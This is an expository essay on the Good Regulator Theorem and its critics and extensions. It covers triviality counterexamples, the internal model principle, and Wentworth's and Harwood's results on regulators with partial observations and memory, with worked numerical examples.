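Thobani (*Synthese*, 2024) supports the third step with the example of a golf putter. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter (from 60 to 120 degrees, so that the ball always goes forward), and Z is whether the ball goes in. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle, so a putter that stays at 63 degrees succeeds every time. H(Z) is therefore zero, which makes the putter an optimal regulator, and its constant angle is a function of the hole's location. But I(S;R) is also zero, because knowing the angle tells you nothing about where the hole is. Thobani concludes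 that the putter isn't a model of the hole or of anything else.

A golfer who lines up each shot would also be optimal on this ground and equally simple in Conant and Ashby's sense. Their theorem applies to both golfers and gives no way to tell which one is taking the hole into account.

Wentworth's example is at the other extreme. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, he calls the notion of a model "rather silly" because the system could be very complex and the regulator just the identity function, which returns S unchanged. If the outcome in the three-state example were Z = (S − R) mod 3, copying the state would hold the outcome at 0, and the action would carry all 1.585 bits of information about S.

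The copying regulator has the information that the putter lacks. Wentworth objects that it didn't have to infer this information, because Conant and Ashby's proof gives it the exact state as an input. I think step 3 is less obvious here than for the putter, since an accurate copy of something is close to what many people mean by a model. But a copy of the present state doesn't help predict the next one.

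Wentworth's first repair is to read the paper charitably, so that the regulator sees an observation X that determines S. For example, S might be the temperature of a room and X a photograph of a thermometer. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary variation must then respond the same way to every photograph that shows the same temperature, whatever the lighting. It behaves as if it had read the temperature and discarded the photograph, although Wentworth stresses that it need not contain a separate step for this. The repair gives the copying regulator a real task, because it must now work out S from X. It doesn't affect the putter, because 63 degrees is a function of S whatever the golfer sees.

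### How to answer a triviality argument

A triviality argument shows that a definition covers things it shouldn't. Thobani lists three possible responses: tighten the definition, drop the concept, or accept the consequences of the concept being wider than people thought.

Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof would still hold without the concept of a model, but it would no longer support their advice to designers or their conclusion about the brain.

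The more popular response is to tighten the definition. An obvious first step is to require that the regulator make some difference, which the putter does not.

### Comparing a regulator with none

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, builds this comparison into the definition of good regulation. He treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a string of output. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. R is a good regulator if the output is simpler with R than with a null regulator, which only ever sends zeros:

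Δ = K(output without R) − K(output with R) > 0.

The putter fails this test, since the ball goes in whether or not anyone aims.

Ruffini also has a stricter definition of a model. R contains a model of W if knowing R shortens the shortest description of W, or in symbols (and ignoring a small error term) if

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R) > 0.

A program that always does the same thing can be very short, and so can one that copies its input. A program that short can't share more than a few bits of information with the world, so this definition excludes both of the original examples.

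The definition is an improvement, but Ruffini's argument that good regulators tend to satisfy it is weaker. He gives each program a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length. He then proves that, given the output, the posterior probability of any particular pair (W,R) is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), and concludes that a low M is exponentially unlikely when Δ is large.

However, the posterior of every such pair is at most about 2^(−Δ), even when M is high, because the shortest description of the pair can't be much shorter than that of W alone, and W must be at least about as complex as its unregulated output. The bound therefore gives no reason to favour pairs with a high M.

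The mute button on a radio is a counterexample. The radio produces a long, complicated string when unmuted and silence when muted, so Δ is very large, but the button is a one-line program that has nothing in common with the broadcast. Each pair of broadcast and button has a low posterior because any particular broadcast is improbable, but there are so many possible broadcasts that their combined probability is not low. Ruffini recommends looking for a large Δ across many tasks, but the mute button achieves that too.

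### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, control theory's version of the claim, uses a more demanding notion of a model. For example, once a device has cancelled a steady hum, it has no error left to react to, but it must keep producing the cancelling tone. It therefore needs its own oscillator running at the hum's frequency.

The principle is really a family of results. Thobani examines a general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, because it isn't limited to linear systems. It divides the world into an exosystem, which is the source of the disturbances, a plant, which is the thing to be kept in good condition, and a controller. Their states are E, P and C. The version has four assumptions:

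- **Internal stability:** the state of the exosystem determines the states of the plant and the controller.
- **Exosystem detectability:** while regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states is enough to work out the exosystem's initial state.
- **Perfect regulation:** the whole system stays in a set of good states, at least in the long run.
- **Error feedback:** while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state, since there is no error to correct.

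The conclusion is that the controller meets two criteria, which together define an internal model:

- **Autonomy:** the controller's states follow a transition rule of their own.
- **Injective mapping:** C = f(E), where f sends different exosystem states to different controller states.

The second criterion appears to exclude the putter, because a constant function sends every state to the same place.

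*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on LessWrong with the same title as Baez's, proves injectivity in a few lines. Suppose two different good states of the whole system had the same controller state. By error feedback, the controller's next state would also be the same in both cases, and so would all its later states. Nobody could then tell from the controller's history which of the two states the system had started in, which contradicts detectability.

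A reader comments that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Detectability matches the system's states to sequences of controller states, and autonomy matches those sequences to single controller states, so the system's states must match the controller's. The author replies that this "sounds about right", and that the interesting claim is that working controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions.

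Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, doubt that controllers generally meet the principle's assumptions. They call error feedback, which requires the controller to run on its own while the target is met, quite a strong assumption. Many controllers have to keep a noisy system within a margin around a target, such as a room with a draughty window between 19°C and 25°C. Such a controller has to keep reacting to the noise even while the temperature is within that range, so it never runs on its own. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which amounts to Thobani's internal stability.

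Detectability has a different problem. The LessWrong post treats it as a choice of labels: if two states of the environment always lead to the same behaviour by the controller, we can merge them. Merging seems reasonable, since no controller can be expected to model a difference that never affects it, but it also means that the putter counts as a model again. The hole's location never affects the angle, so all the locations merge into one, and a putter with one state matches a world with one state. The post acknowledges that some systems end up with this trivial match.

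*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, another forum post, makes a similar complaint about the linear version, in which a controller that drives the error to zero must contain, as a factor in its equations, the part that generates the signal it has to follow. The post argues that this only shows that one notion of "containing a model" is equivalent to another, and reports that an engineering teacher called the result trivial. A commenter who mentions "my own version" of the theorem, so presumably Wentworth, fully agrees with the post about the 1970 result and "at least somewhat" agrees about his own. The linear result is still useful to engineers, however easy it is to prove, because it specifies something the controller has to contain.

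### A bicycle's suspension

Thobani's main objection is that even the two criteria together are too weak. His first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, with state (H, ΔH), its height and the change in its height by the next step. The controller is the spring, with state (L, ΔL), its length and the change in its length. The plant is the frame, and regulation is perfect whenever the frame is neither rising nor falling.

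Thobani stipulates that each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, and that the ground levels out. Each change in height is half the one before, until a change is smaller than 0.1, and after that the ground is flat. For example, if the ground starts at height 0 and first rises by 0.8, it reaches heights of 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and stays there.

The pair (H, ΔH) determines the next pair, and the spring's state corresponds one-to-one to the ground's. So the spring's next state is also a function of its present state, even though the ground is constantly pushing on it. The spring meets both criteria, and Thobani argues that the example satisfies the four assumptions too. But the spring's length matches the height of the ground only because the ground is acting on it, so the spring isn't predicting the ground.

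The example's physics is doubtful. A real suspension spring would settle at about the same length on any flat stretch, high or low, because it carries the same weight. A spring pressed against a fixed ceiling would behave as Thobani needs. More importantly, the frame is steady exactly when the ground is flat, so regulation becomes perfect because the bumps end. Like the putter, the spring gets credit for success it did nothing to bring about.

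A defender of the principle could exclude the spring by requiring that the exosystem not affect the controller at all while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle in support of internal models don't check whether their own cases meet this condition, and that a different counterexample meets it anyway.

### A rock with a clock

Waves reach a beach at regular times, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays there, unaffected by later waves. The rock also contains a clock, such as a reliable pattern of radioactive emissions, which is in a different state at every moment.

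The rock's state is the clock's state together with the rock's location. Since the waves alternate, this is enough to work out the height of the current wave:

| | Even times | Odd times |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock on the beach** | High | Low |
| **Rock on the seabed** | Low | High |

Thobani now coarse-grains the rock by treating all the states that occur with a high wave as one state and all those that occur with a low wave as another. The coarse-grained rock's two states alternate by a rule of their own and match the two wave heights one-to-one, so it meets both criteria for an internal model. The same method works for any exosystem with a definite transition rule, as long as the controller contains a clock and some trace of how the exosystem started. Thobani adapts the method from an older debate about whether a rock could count as running any simple computation, to which David Chalmers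 contributed in 1996.

The grouping may seem drawn to fit the answer. Thobani partly agrees, and uses the point to explain why nobody could use the rock as a model. The clock has infinitely many states, so each group is an infinitely long list that nobody could store. There is generally no reason to expect the states in a group to have anything else in common.

In his own example, however, they do. The table above is easy to remember, and anyone who could read the clock and see where the rock lay could predict the next wave without looking at the sea.

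But the knowledge of how waves behave is in the table, and the rock contributes only the time and the height of the first wave. Suppose the waves never alternated, so that a high first wave meant high waves for ever. The same rock, unchanged, would match them just as well, with the beach states in one group and the seabed states in the other. We therefore can't tell from the rock which rule the waves follow.

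The rock counterexample depends on grouping the rock's states. Without the grouping, a high wave occurs with many different rock states, so no function maps waves to rock states. A rule against coarse-graining the controller would remove this counterexample.

It wouldn't remove every counterexample of the same kind. We could replace the rock with a lamp that the first wave sets to bright or dim. After that, the lamp switches between the two by itself each time a wave is due, and the sea never affects it again. Its two states match the waves without any grouping, and it meets both criteria. But it is much less obvious that the lamp isn't a model of the waves. Tide clocks work in roughly this way, and it seems natural to say that a tide clock models the tide. I suspect the rock is a convincing non-model largely because of the grouping.

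The lamp controls nothing, so it still shows how little the principle requires of a controller. Wonham's abstract setup, as *The Internal Model Principle* describes it, has a single rule for how the whole system changes and no separate term for the controller's actions. If every state counts as good, regulation is perfect whatever the lamp does.

The lamp also can't correct its errors. If a storm made the waves miss a cycle, the lamp would be wrong from then on. Wonham's setup is deterministic, so it excludes such disturbances. If the waves were random, no controller running on its own could stay matched to them. The principle also describes the controller only after the system has reached the good states. It implies nothing about what information the controller needs to get there, although people mostly want a controller to steer a system out of bad states.

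### Predictions that an agent can use

Thobani attributes the problem to how easy it is to find mappings between systems. He suggests that a genuine model has variables that make predictions about variables in the target, and that an agent must be able to use these predictions to succeed at some task. Nothing in the bicycle uses the length of the spring to get information about the ground, and nothing uses the rock to get information about anything. On this view, whether something is a model depends partly on who is using it, so the lamp would become a model once a swimmer began to rely on it.

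Thobani proposes, more tentatively, that a model should also be able to run offline, without influence from its target. Philosophers call this decouplability. A chess player, for example, can work through the next few moves without seeing the board. Someone who knew how the spring's length depended on the ground could infer the ground's present height from the spring, but not what lies ahead.

Thobani treats decouplability as a matter of degree. Even in the stricter version of the principle, an error signal would reach the controller if regulation failed, so the controller is never completely cut off. He thinks a weaker degree of decouplability may be enough, and he sees a bigger fault in the principle, which is that its "models" need not represent anything.

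The offline condition fits the usual reason for believing in internal models. In a 2019 review of biological control that Thobani quotes, Daniel McNamee and Daniel Wolpert write that a model lets an organism consider the consequences of its actions without committing to them. A spring that only responds to the ground beneath it can't do this.

Usability is harder to define. Thobani offers it as an initial suggestion, without a formal definition, and leaves the proof that some tasks require a genuine model to later work.

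One regulator might predict what the system will do and choose its action accordingly, while another looks up the same action in a memorized table. A theorem that only restricts which actions a regulator takes can't distinguish the two. To distinguish them, a theorem would also have to restrict something inside the regulator, such as how much information it can store. Wentworth's second repair to the good regulator theorem takes this approach.

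### Accepting the wider sense

Some researchers, including enactivists, accept a weaker notion of a model. Enactivists explain cognition through an organism's ongoing activity in its environment and are generally sceptical of internal representations. In a 2020 paper that Thobani discusses, Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Karl Friston take the good regulator theorem to mean that the controller's dynamics, including its actions over time, are a model of the environment. Thobani replies that if enactivists don't require representation, they need some other condition to keep the notion of a model from becoming trivial.

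Baltieri and colleagues accept a wide definition but identify its trivial cases. A system M models a system X if there is a map from the states of X onto the states of M such that taking a step in X and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then taking a step in M. Several states of X may map to the same state of M, so M can be a simplified version of X. Whoever describes the two systems, such as an engineer, supplies the map, which need not correspond to any mechanism inside M.

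By this definition, a cockpit clock is a model of the whole aeroplane, including the clock, because the clock's state is part of the aeroplane's and changes by its own rule. Baltieri and colleagues would call this model trivial, because the clock and the rest of the aeroplane don't affect each other, so the time gives no information about the rest. Taken literally, their definition of triviality also covers an exact copy of a system, since the copy leaves out nothing that it could give information about. They cite Thobani's paper in discussing error feedback, but only in connection with decouplability.

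Virgo, Biehl and the same two colleagues go further in a second paper, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, though they allow that the model is trivial for something like a doorstop.

This is a consistent way to accept the wide sense, but it gives up most of what made the original claim exciting. If a model can be trivial, a neuroscientist can't infer anything in particular about what is inside the brain from a proof that it has one. Virgo and colleagues also reject the 1970 paper's practical advice. They don't think their theorem shows that a designer has to begin by building a model.

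## Regulators with noisy or partial observations

The 1970 proof requires the regulator to see the exact state of the system, S, which few real regulators can do. Wentworth in 2021 and Harwood in 2025 studied regulators that see only an observation X, which may be noisy or incomplete. Their results resemble the original theorem, except that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the posterior P(S|X) instead of S.

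### The new set-up

The regulator's policy is now p(R|X), the probability of each action R given each observation X. The observation may not fully determine the state S. The state and action together may not fully determine the outcome Z either, so a conditional distribution P(Z|S,R) replaces the function ψ.

The proofs need two assumptions. First, X is the regulator's only source of information about the state S, so the action R can't reveal anything about S that X doesn't. Second, X is connected to the outcome Z only through S and R, so X doesn't help predict Z once S and R are known.

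In Wentworth's and Harwood's diagrams, an arrow runs from X to S, as when a pilot sees a storm that will later shake the aircraft. If X were a thermometer's reading of S, the arrow would run from S to X. The proofs use only the probabilities, so they hold whichever way the arrow points.

Noise in the outcome can be treated as a case of partial observation. For example, a gust of wind may deflect the hunter's shot after he fires. If S includes the gust, then S and R again determine the outcome exactly, but the hunter no longer sees all of S. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth notes that Conant and Ashby's setting doesn't allow this, because the regulator has to see everything in S.

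### From the state to the posterior

On Wentworth's charitable reading of the 1970 paper, the regulator's observations X determine the system's state S. Conant and Ashby's lemma then still applies, even if different observations lead the regulator to take different actions R in the same state. Picking one action for each state makes R a function of S.

If X doesn't determine S, this argument fails, as the earlier example of a sensor that is right nine times in ten illustrates. For this case Wentworth changed the criterion from entropy to expected utility:

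E[u(Z)] = Σₓ P(x) Σᵣ p(r|x) U(r, x),

where

U(r, x) = Σₛ P(s|x) Σ_z P(z|r, s) u(z)

is the expected utility of taking action r after observation x. Each observation contributes its own term, so the designer can again choose case by case.

The expected utility U(r, x) depends on the observation x only through the posterior P(s|x). If two observations have the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility after either one, so the same actions are optimal for both. An optimal regulator that always breaks ties between actions in the same way is therefore a function of the posterior.

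In the first section's example, 10% of the machines have a fault. If some machines have a buzzer instead of a warning light, with the same error rates, either signal raises the probability of a fault to one third. If stopping a machine loses one hour and leaving a faulty one running loses four, ignoring a signal loses 1.33 hours on average, so the regulator should stop the machine for either signal.

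The result covers only the simplest regulators because actions can tie. If leaving a faulty machine running loses exactly three hours, then stopping and carrying on are equally good after either signal. A regulator that stops for lights and ignores buzzers is then optimal, but it isn't a function of the posterior. Wentworth excludes it as unnecessarily complex, "in exactly the same sense" as Conant and Ashby, but his sense is slightly wider. Their proof removed randomness, and this regulator has none, since the signal determines its action. To exclude it, "simple" has to mean that the posterior alone determines the action.

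Engineers had known a more general result for decades. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent acts repeatedly on a system it can't fully see, and its actions can affect both the state and what it observes next. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent can try to step east or west, but one time in ten it moves in the opposite direction. Suppose it starts on a random square other than the goal, tries to step east and doesn't see the goal. The probabilities that it is now on each of the four squares, from west to east, are 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to step east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

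This distribution is the agent's posterior given everything it has done and seen, and Kaelbling and colleagues call it the belief state. An agent that has the belief state can't learn anything more about its present position from its history, or use that history to earn more reward on average. *A Simpler Model*, an online introduction to these problems, credits the result to Åström and Striebel, who published separate papers in 1965. Wentworth's version applies much the same idea to a single decision.

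### Harwood's proof for entropy

Wentworth left the minimum-entropy case open because the best response to one observation can then depend on how the regulator responds to the others. He compared this to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* avoids the difficulty by comparing whole outcome distributions.

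Suppose that an observation x occurs with probability p, and that the regulator then takes r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q. Let A₁ be the distribution of outcomes when the regulator takes r₁ after x:

A₁(z) = Σₛ P(s|x) P(z|r₁, s).

Let A₂ be the same for r₂, and let B be the distribution of outcomes when the regulator sees anything other than x. The overall distribution is

P = p[qA₁ + (1 − q)A₂] + (1 − p)B,

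which we can regroup as

P = qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂,

where P₁ = pA₁ + (1 − p)B and P₂ = pA₂ + (1 − p)B.

P₁ and P₂ are the distributions that would result from always taking r₁ or always taking r₂ after x. The regulator's other decisions affect only B, which is the same in both.

From here the proof follows Harwood's earlier argument about ties. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of P₁ and P₂ is always worse than the better of the two, unless they are identical.

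An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only when P₁ = P₂, which means A₁ = A₂. If it uses more than two actions, the same argument applies to any pair, with the others included in B. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes after a given observation lead to the same distribution of outcomes, which is the counterpart of the 1970 lemma. Removing the unnecessary randomness makes R a function of X.

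It remains to show that R is also a function of the posterior. Harwood mentions only that a similar concavity argument works, but the details are easy to fill in. Suppose x and x′ have the same posterior and occur with probabilities p and p′, and the regulator takes r₁ after x and r₂ after x′. Since the posteriors match, each action has the same distribution of outcomes after x as after x′. The overall distribution of outcomes is therefore the same as if the regulator saw a single observation with probability p + p′, then took r₁ with probability p/(p + p′) and r₂ otherwise.

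The difference between x and x′ works like a coin toss, and the same argument applies. If r₁ and r₂ lead to different distributions of outcomes, the regulator would do better to pick one of them and take it after both observations. If they lead to the same distribution, the regulator doesn't need to distinguish x from x′.

When X determines S, the posterior puts all its probability on one state, so any function of the posterior is a function of S. The 1970 theorem is therefore a special case of Harwood's. Harwood's proof also allows the outcome to be random even when S and R are fixed, although an earlier version of the post assumed that S and R determined the outcome.

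### An example with three observations

Let S be 0 or 1, and let the regulator see one of three equally likely observations, a, b or c. The probability that S = 1 is 0.9 after a or b and 0.2 after c. The regulator chooses R = 0 or R = 1, and the outcome Z is 0 if S and R match and 1 if they differ.

There are eight lookup tables from observations to actions. They form four pairs, because inverting every action swaps the two outcomes without changing the entropy:

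| Actions after a, b, c | Inverted actions | P(Z = 1) before inverting | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.133 | 0.567 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.971 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.971 |

If the regulator takes actions 1, 1 and 0 after a, b and c respectively, it fails to match S with probability 0.1 after a, 0.1 after b and 0.2 after c, for an average of 0.133. If it instead takes action 0 after b, the probability of failure after b rises to 0.9 and the average to 0.4.

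All four tables that treat a and b differently have an entropy of 0.971 bits, which is worse than ignoring the observation. As in the proof, a regulator that uses 1, 0, 0 produces the same outcome distribution as one that tosses a fair coin to choose between 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0. Those two tables have an average entropy of 0.742 bits, and mixing them adds 0.229 bits.

Neither of the best tables is a function of S, although both are functions of the posterior. Under the table 1, 1, 0, for example, the regulator takes R = 1 in state 1 if it has seen a or b, but R = 0 if it has seen c.

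The example also shows that Wentworth's worry was partly right. The best action after c is 0 if the regulator takes 1 after a and b, but 1 if it takes 0 after them. So when the objective is entropy, the posterior after c isn't enough to determine the best action, and the designer has to choose the whole rule from posteriors to actions at once.

### Behaviour and structure

Harwood describes all these theorems as behavioural rather than structural. They restrict which actions follow which observations, but not what happens inside the regulator. In the example, the best regulator could apply Bayes' rule to each observation and take R = 1 whenever the probability of S = 1 is above one half. It could also be a three-row table that the designer worked out in advance. Harwood adds that "posterior" is just a name for a conditional distribution here, and that the theorem doesn't require the regulator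 to hold or update any beliefs.

An observer can't generally work out the posterior from the action either. If the probability of S = 1 after a were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the actions 1, 1, 0 would still be optimal, so the regulator would respond the same way to two different posteriors. Harwood accepts that in some settings a good regulator takes the same action after every observation. The fixed putter still meets the theorem's condition, because a constant is also a function of the posterior. The theorem does rule out a simple optimal regulator that responds to details of X that are irrelevant to S, such as the lighting in a photograph of a thermometer.

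Research on POMDPs gives further reason not to infer that an optimal agent computes a posterior. Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state, and a policy, which turns the belief state into an action. But they also show that for some problems a designer can extract from the solution a controller that has a finite number of internal states and does no probability calculations while it runs.

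Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give general conditions under which an agent can replace its whole history with a summary and still act optimally. The summary must be enough to predict both the expected reward of each action and its own next value. The belief state meets both conditions, but for some problems a simpler summary does too. In one of their examples, a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the agent needs only the posterior mean. They also point out that computing the belief state requires perfect knowledge of the system's dynamics. An agent that has to learn without a model must use some other summary.

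### When the posterior is not enough

The theorems can fail if X is connected to the outcome by a route other than S and R. Suppose that in the example with three observations, the regulator's wires are crossed whenever it observes b, so the outcome is then the opposite of S XOR R. The posteriors over S are still 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. But the actions 1, 0, 0 now give an outcome entropy of 0.567 bits, while 1, 1, 0 give 0.971 bits, so the regulator has to treat a and b differently even though they have the same posterior.

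The theorem holds again if the wiring counts as part of the state. The posteriors after a and b then differ, because b reveals that the wires are crossed. But the more of X the designer has to include in S, the less the theorem implies. If S includes everything the regulator sees, no two observations have the same posterior, and the theorem implies only that R is a function of X.

A similar problem arises when the goal depends on the past. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) studies controllers meant to keep a system within a safe region at every step. The probability of success is the expected value of a product, with a factor of 1 for each safe step and 0 for each unsafe one. For this kind of goal, the controller needs more than the posterior over the present state, because success also depends on whether the earlier states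 were safe.

For example, suppose that a drone must never enter a restricted zone. It is equally likely to be over the north field or the south field, and the two positions require opposite turns. If the drone could have reached the north field only by crossing the zone, it has already failed if it is there, so the controller should choose the turn that suits the south field. If this is true of the south field instead, the controller should choose the opposite turn. The posterior over the drone's position is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to determine the best turn.

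In an earlier paper that Lesser and Oishi discuss, Ding and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable to the state to record whether the system has been safe so far. The posterior over this enlarged state is a sufficient summary of the history. Lesser and Oishi derive their own summary without adding the variable and find that it amounts to the same distribution.

Wentworth's and Harwood's theorems also take the probabilities as given. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that the regulator never sees the outcome and is therefore "working in the dark". Harwood replied that a regulator that knows the dynamics can predict the outcome without seeing it, and that the theorem is about optimal behaviour, not about how a regulator might learn that behaviour by trial and error. When the commenter asked for a practical example, Harwood answered that the set-up was a toy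 model and that he didn't think he could find an example to meet all the objections.

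## Regulators that learn their goal after observing

The theorems about partial observation restrict which action follows which observation, but not what the regulator stores in between. Wentworth's second repair, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the regulator a memory. The result, which readers often call the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, is that under four conditions the states of the memory must match the posteriors P(S|X) one-to-one.

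### A bet at an unknown price

The regulator sees an observation X and stores a memory M, which is a function of X. Information Y then arrives and determines which decision problem the regulator faces. The regulator no longer has access to X, so it must choose its action R from M and Y alone. The outcome Z depends on R, S and Y. Wentworth looks for the M that holds the least information while still allowing the regulator to maximize expected utility.

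Suppose a bettor inspects a horse in the morning. S is 1 if the horse wins that day's race and 0 if it loses. The inspection has four equally likely results, a, b, c and d, after which the probability of a win is 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. In the afternoon a bookmaker offers, at a price t, a ticket that pays 1 if the horse wins. The price is Y, and the bettor's action is to buy the ticket or not. If p is the posterior probability of a win, buying earns p − t on average, so the bettor should buy whenever p is above t.

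If the price is always 0.5, the bettor should buy after b, c or d and not after a. The memory then needs only two values, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and its entropy is 0.81 bits.

If the price may be 0.5 or 0.75, the bettor also has to distinguish d from b and c, because at 0.75 the ticket is worth buying only after d. The memory now needs three values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The posterior has the same entropy because it also takes three values with these probabilities. Storing X would take 2 bits, and the extra half bit would only record whether the bettor had seen b or c.

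Wentworth's calculation treats Y as independent of X and S, so the bookmaker's price is not evidence about the horse. If the price arrived together with the result of the race, the bettor wouldn't need to remember anything.

### The proof in two directions

A strategy after observation x is a rule that gives a response to every possible y. Its expected utility depends on x only through the posterior, as the expected utility of a single action did in Wentworth's previous result. To keep the proof short, Wentworth assumes that exactly one strategy is optimal after each observation.

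Suppose x and x′ have the same posterior, so the same strategy is optimal after both. If M took different values after x and x′, the designer could merge them without changing what the regulator does. Merging lowers the entropy of M, so an M with the least possible information has the same value after x and x′.

Suppose instead that x and x′ have different posteriors. This direction needs what Wentworth calls a "sufficiently rich set of games", meaning that for any two different posteriors, the optimal actions differ for some value of Y. If M had the same value after x and x′, the regulator would have the same information in both cases when Y took that value. It would have to respond the same way, which would be suboptimal in at least one case. An optimal regulator's M must therefore take different values after x and x′.

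Putting the two directions together,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The values of M correspond one-to-one with the posteriors, so M is the posterior up to a relabelling.

Wentworth writes that the conclusion still holds without a unique optimal strategy, but the rich set then has to meet a stricter condition. Suppose the only price is 0.6. After a, the bettor should refuse; after d, the bettor should buy; and after b or c, either choice is optimal. The sets of optimal actions differ for all three posteriors, yet a memory with two values is enough, because the bettor can treat b and c like a. When ties are possible, the memory has to separate two posteriors only if some value of Y leaves them with no optimal action in common.

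### How much depends on each condition

Wentworth's first condition is that the regulator plays optimally, and the proof needs this to hold exactly. The table compares four memories for the bettor:

| What M records | Bits | Average profit at t = 0.5 | Average profit at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 2 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| The posterior | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| Whether X was a | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0 |
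| Nothing | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |

Merging 0.6 with 0.9 saves 0.69 bits. It costs the bettor nothing at the lower price, but at the higher price it costs 0.0375 per play, which is all the profit the bettor could have made at that price. If both prices are equally common, merging reduces the average profit by a fifth, from 0.094 to 0.075. Whether saving 0.69 bits is worth that loss depends on what memory costs.

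The theorem doesn't allow any such trade. If the bookmaker asked for 0.75 only once in a thousand races, merging would reduce the average payoff by just 0.0000375 per race, but the theorem would still require the full 1.5 bits. Any price with positive probability affects the optimal memory as much as one that occurs every day. Real regulators make small mistakes, and a later part of the theory studies how much each extra bit of memory increases the payoff.

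The second condition is that the information arrives in stages and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts. If the bettor could look at the horse again after hearing the price, no memory would be necessary. The bettor has to remember more than a decision because the price comes after the inspection. A bettor who already knew the price could decide during the inspection and store only "buy" or "don't buy", which takes 0.81 bits at either price.

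Only the first direction of the proof uses the third condition, which penalizes storing information. Without this condition, M must still distinguish between different posteriors, but it may also contain any amount of irrelevant detail. For example, the bettor could keep a photograph of the horse and leave all the reasoning until the afternoon.

The theorem also covers only one kind of resource use, the average length of a record in an efficient code. For example, a code that uses 0 for a posterior of 0.6, 10 for 0.2 and 11 for 0.9 takes 1.5 binary digits on average. If the memory is instead a pair of switches, it has four settings whether or not the bettor uses them all, so merging b with c saves nothing. The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to work out which observations have the same posterior. For a complicated X, that computation could easily take more resources than the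 merging saves in storage.

The fourth condition, a rich set of problems, is demanding when X can lead to many different posteriors. With two possible states, the set is rich if there is a price strictly between every two different posteriors. Each price adds at most one to the number of groups the memory must distinguish, so a hundred different posteriors would need at least 99 prices. If the probability after c were 0.65 instead of 0.6, the prices 0.5 and 0.75 would no longer be enough, because the bettor could still play optimally with 1.5 bits although the posterior would have an entropy of 2 bits.

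With more than two states, the bets also have to cover the right events. If there are three horses and the bookmaker only takes bets on the first, the bettor doesn't need to remember how the remaining probability divides between the other two. The memory then only has to match the part of the posterior that the bets depend on.

A reader who reviewed Wentworth's post was impressed that it seemed to make a claim about neural networks provable, or at least provable under plausible conditions. The claim was that artificial neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The fourth condition gives this some support, since varied tasks make more features of the environment worth remembering. But the proof doesn't apply directly, because training usually stops short of an exactly optimal network and doesn't generally minimize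 the information the network stores.

### The minimal map theorem

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* objects that the result is "obviously just a corollary" of the minimal map theorem, an earlier result about summarizing data. The minimal map theorem has two parts. First, the posterior P(S|X) keeps all the information in X about S:

I(S; P(S|X)) = I(S; X).

Second, anyone who has another summary of X that keeps all this information can calculate the posterior from it, so no such summary can have lower entropy than the posterior. Statisticians therefore call the posterior a minimal sufficient statistic.

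Both parts have short proofs. For the first, imagine that the bettor loses the notes from the inspection but remembers that the probability of a win came out at 0.6. The right probability is still 0.6, so losing the notes hasn't made the bettor any less certain about the race. For the second, let g(X) be a summary that keeps all the information about S. Once g(X) is known, the rest of X adds nothing about S, so

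P(S|X) = P(S|g(X)),

and the right-hand side depends only on g(X).

In the betting example, X contains 0.201 bits of information about the result of the race. The 1.5-bit memory keeps all of this, and the 0.81-bit memory keeps 0.142 bits. An optimal memory can be much larger than the information it holds about the system because the inspection is a noisy guide to the race, and most of the entropy of M comes from that noise.

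Wentworth uses the minimal map theorem to explain his own result, so the objection is partly accurate. But that theorem covers only information, not actions or payoffs. Wentworth adds the link from optimal decisions to information by showing that a rich set of problems forces the regulator to keep everything in X that is relevant to S. Blackwell's theorem is an older and more general result about this link. Wentworth's step is easy because assuming that every two posteriors call for different actions in some problem is nearly the same as assuming that the memory must separate them. The first assumption can still be checked in a particular case, as with the bookmaker's prices, and it can turn out to be false.

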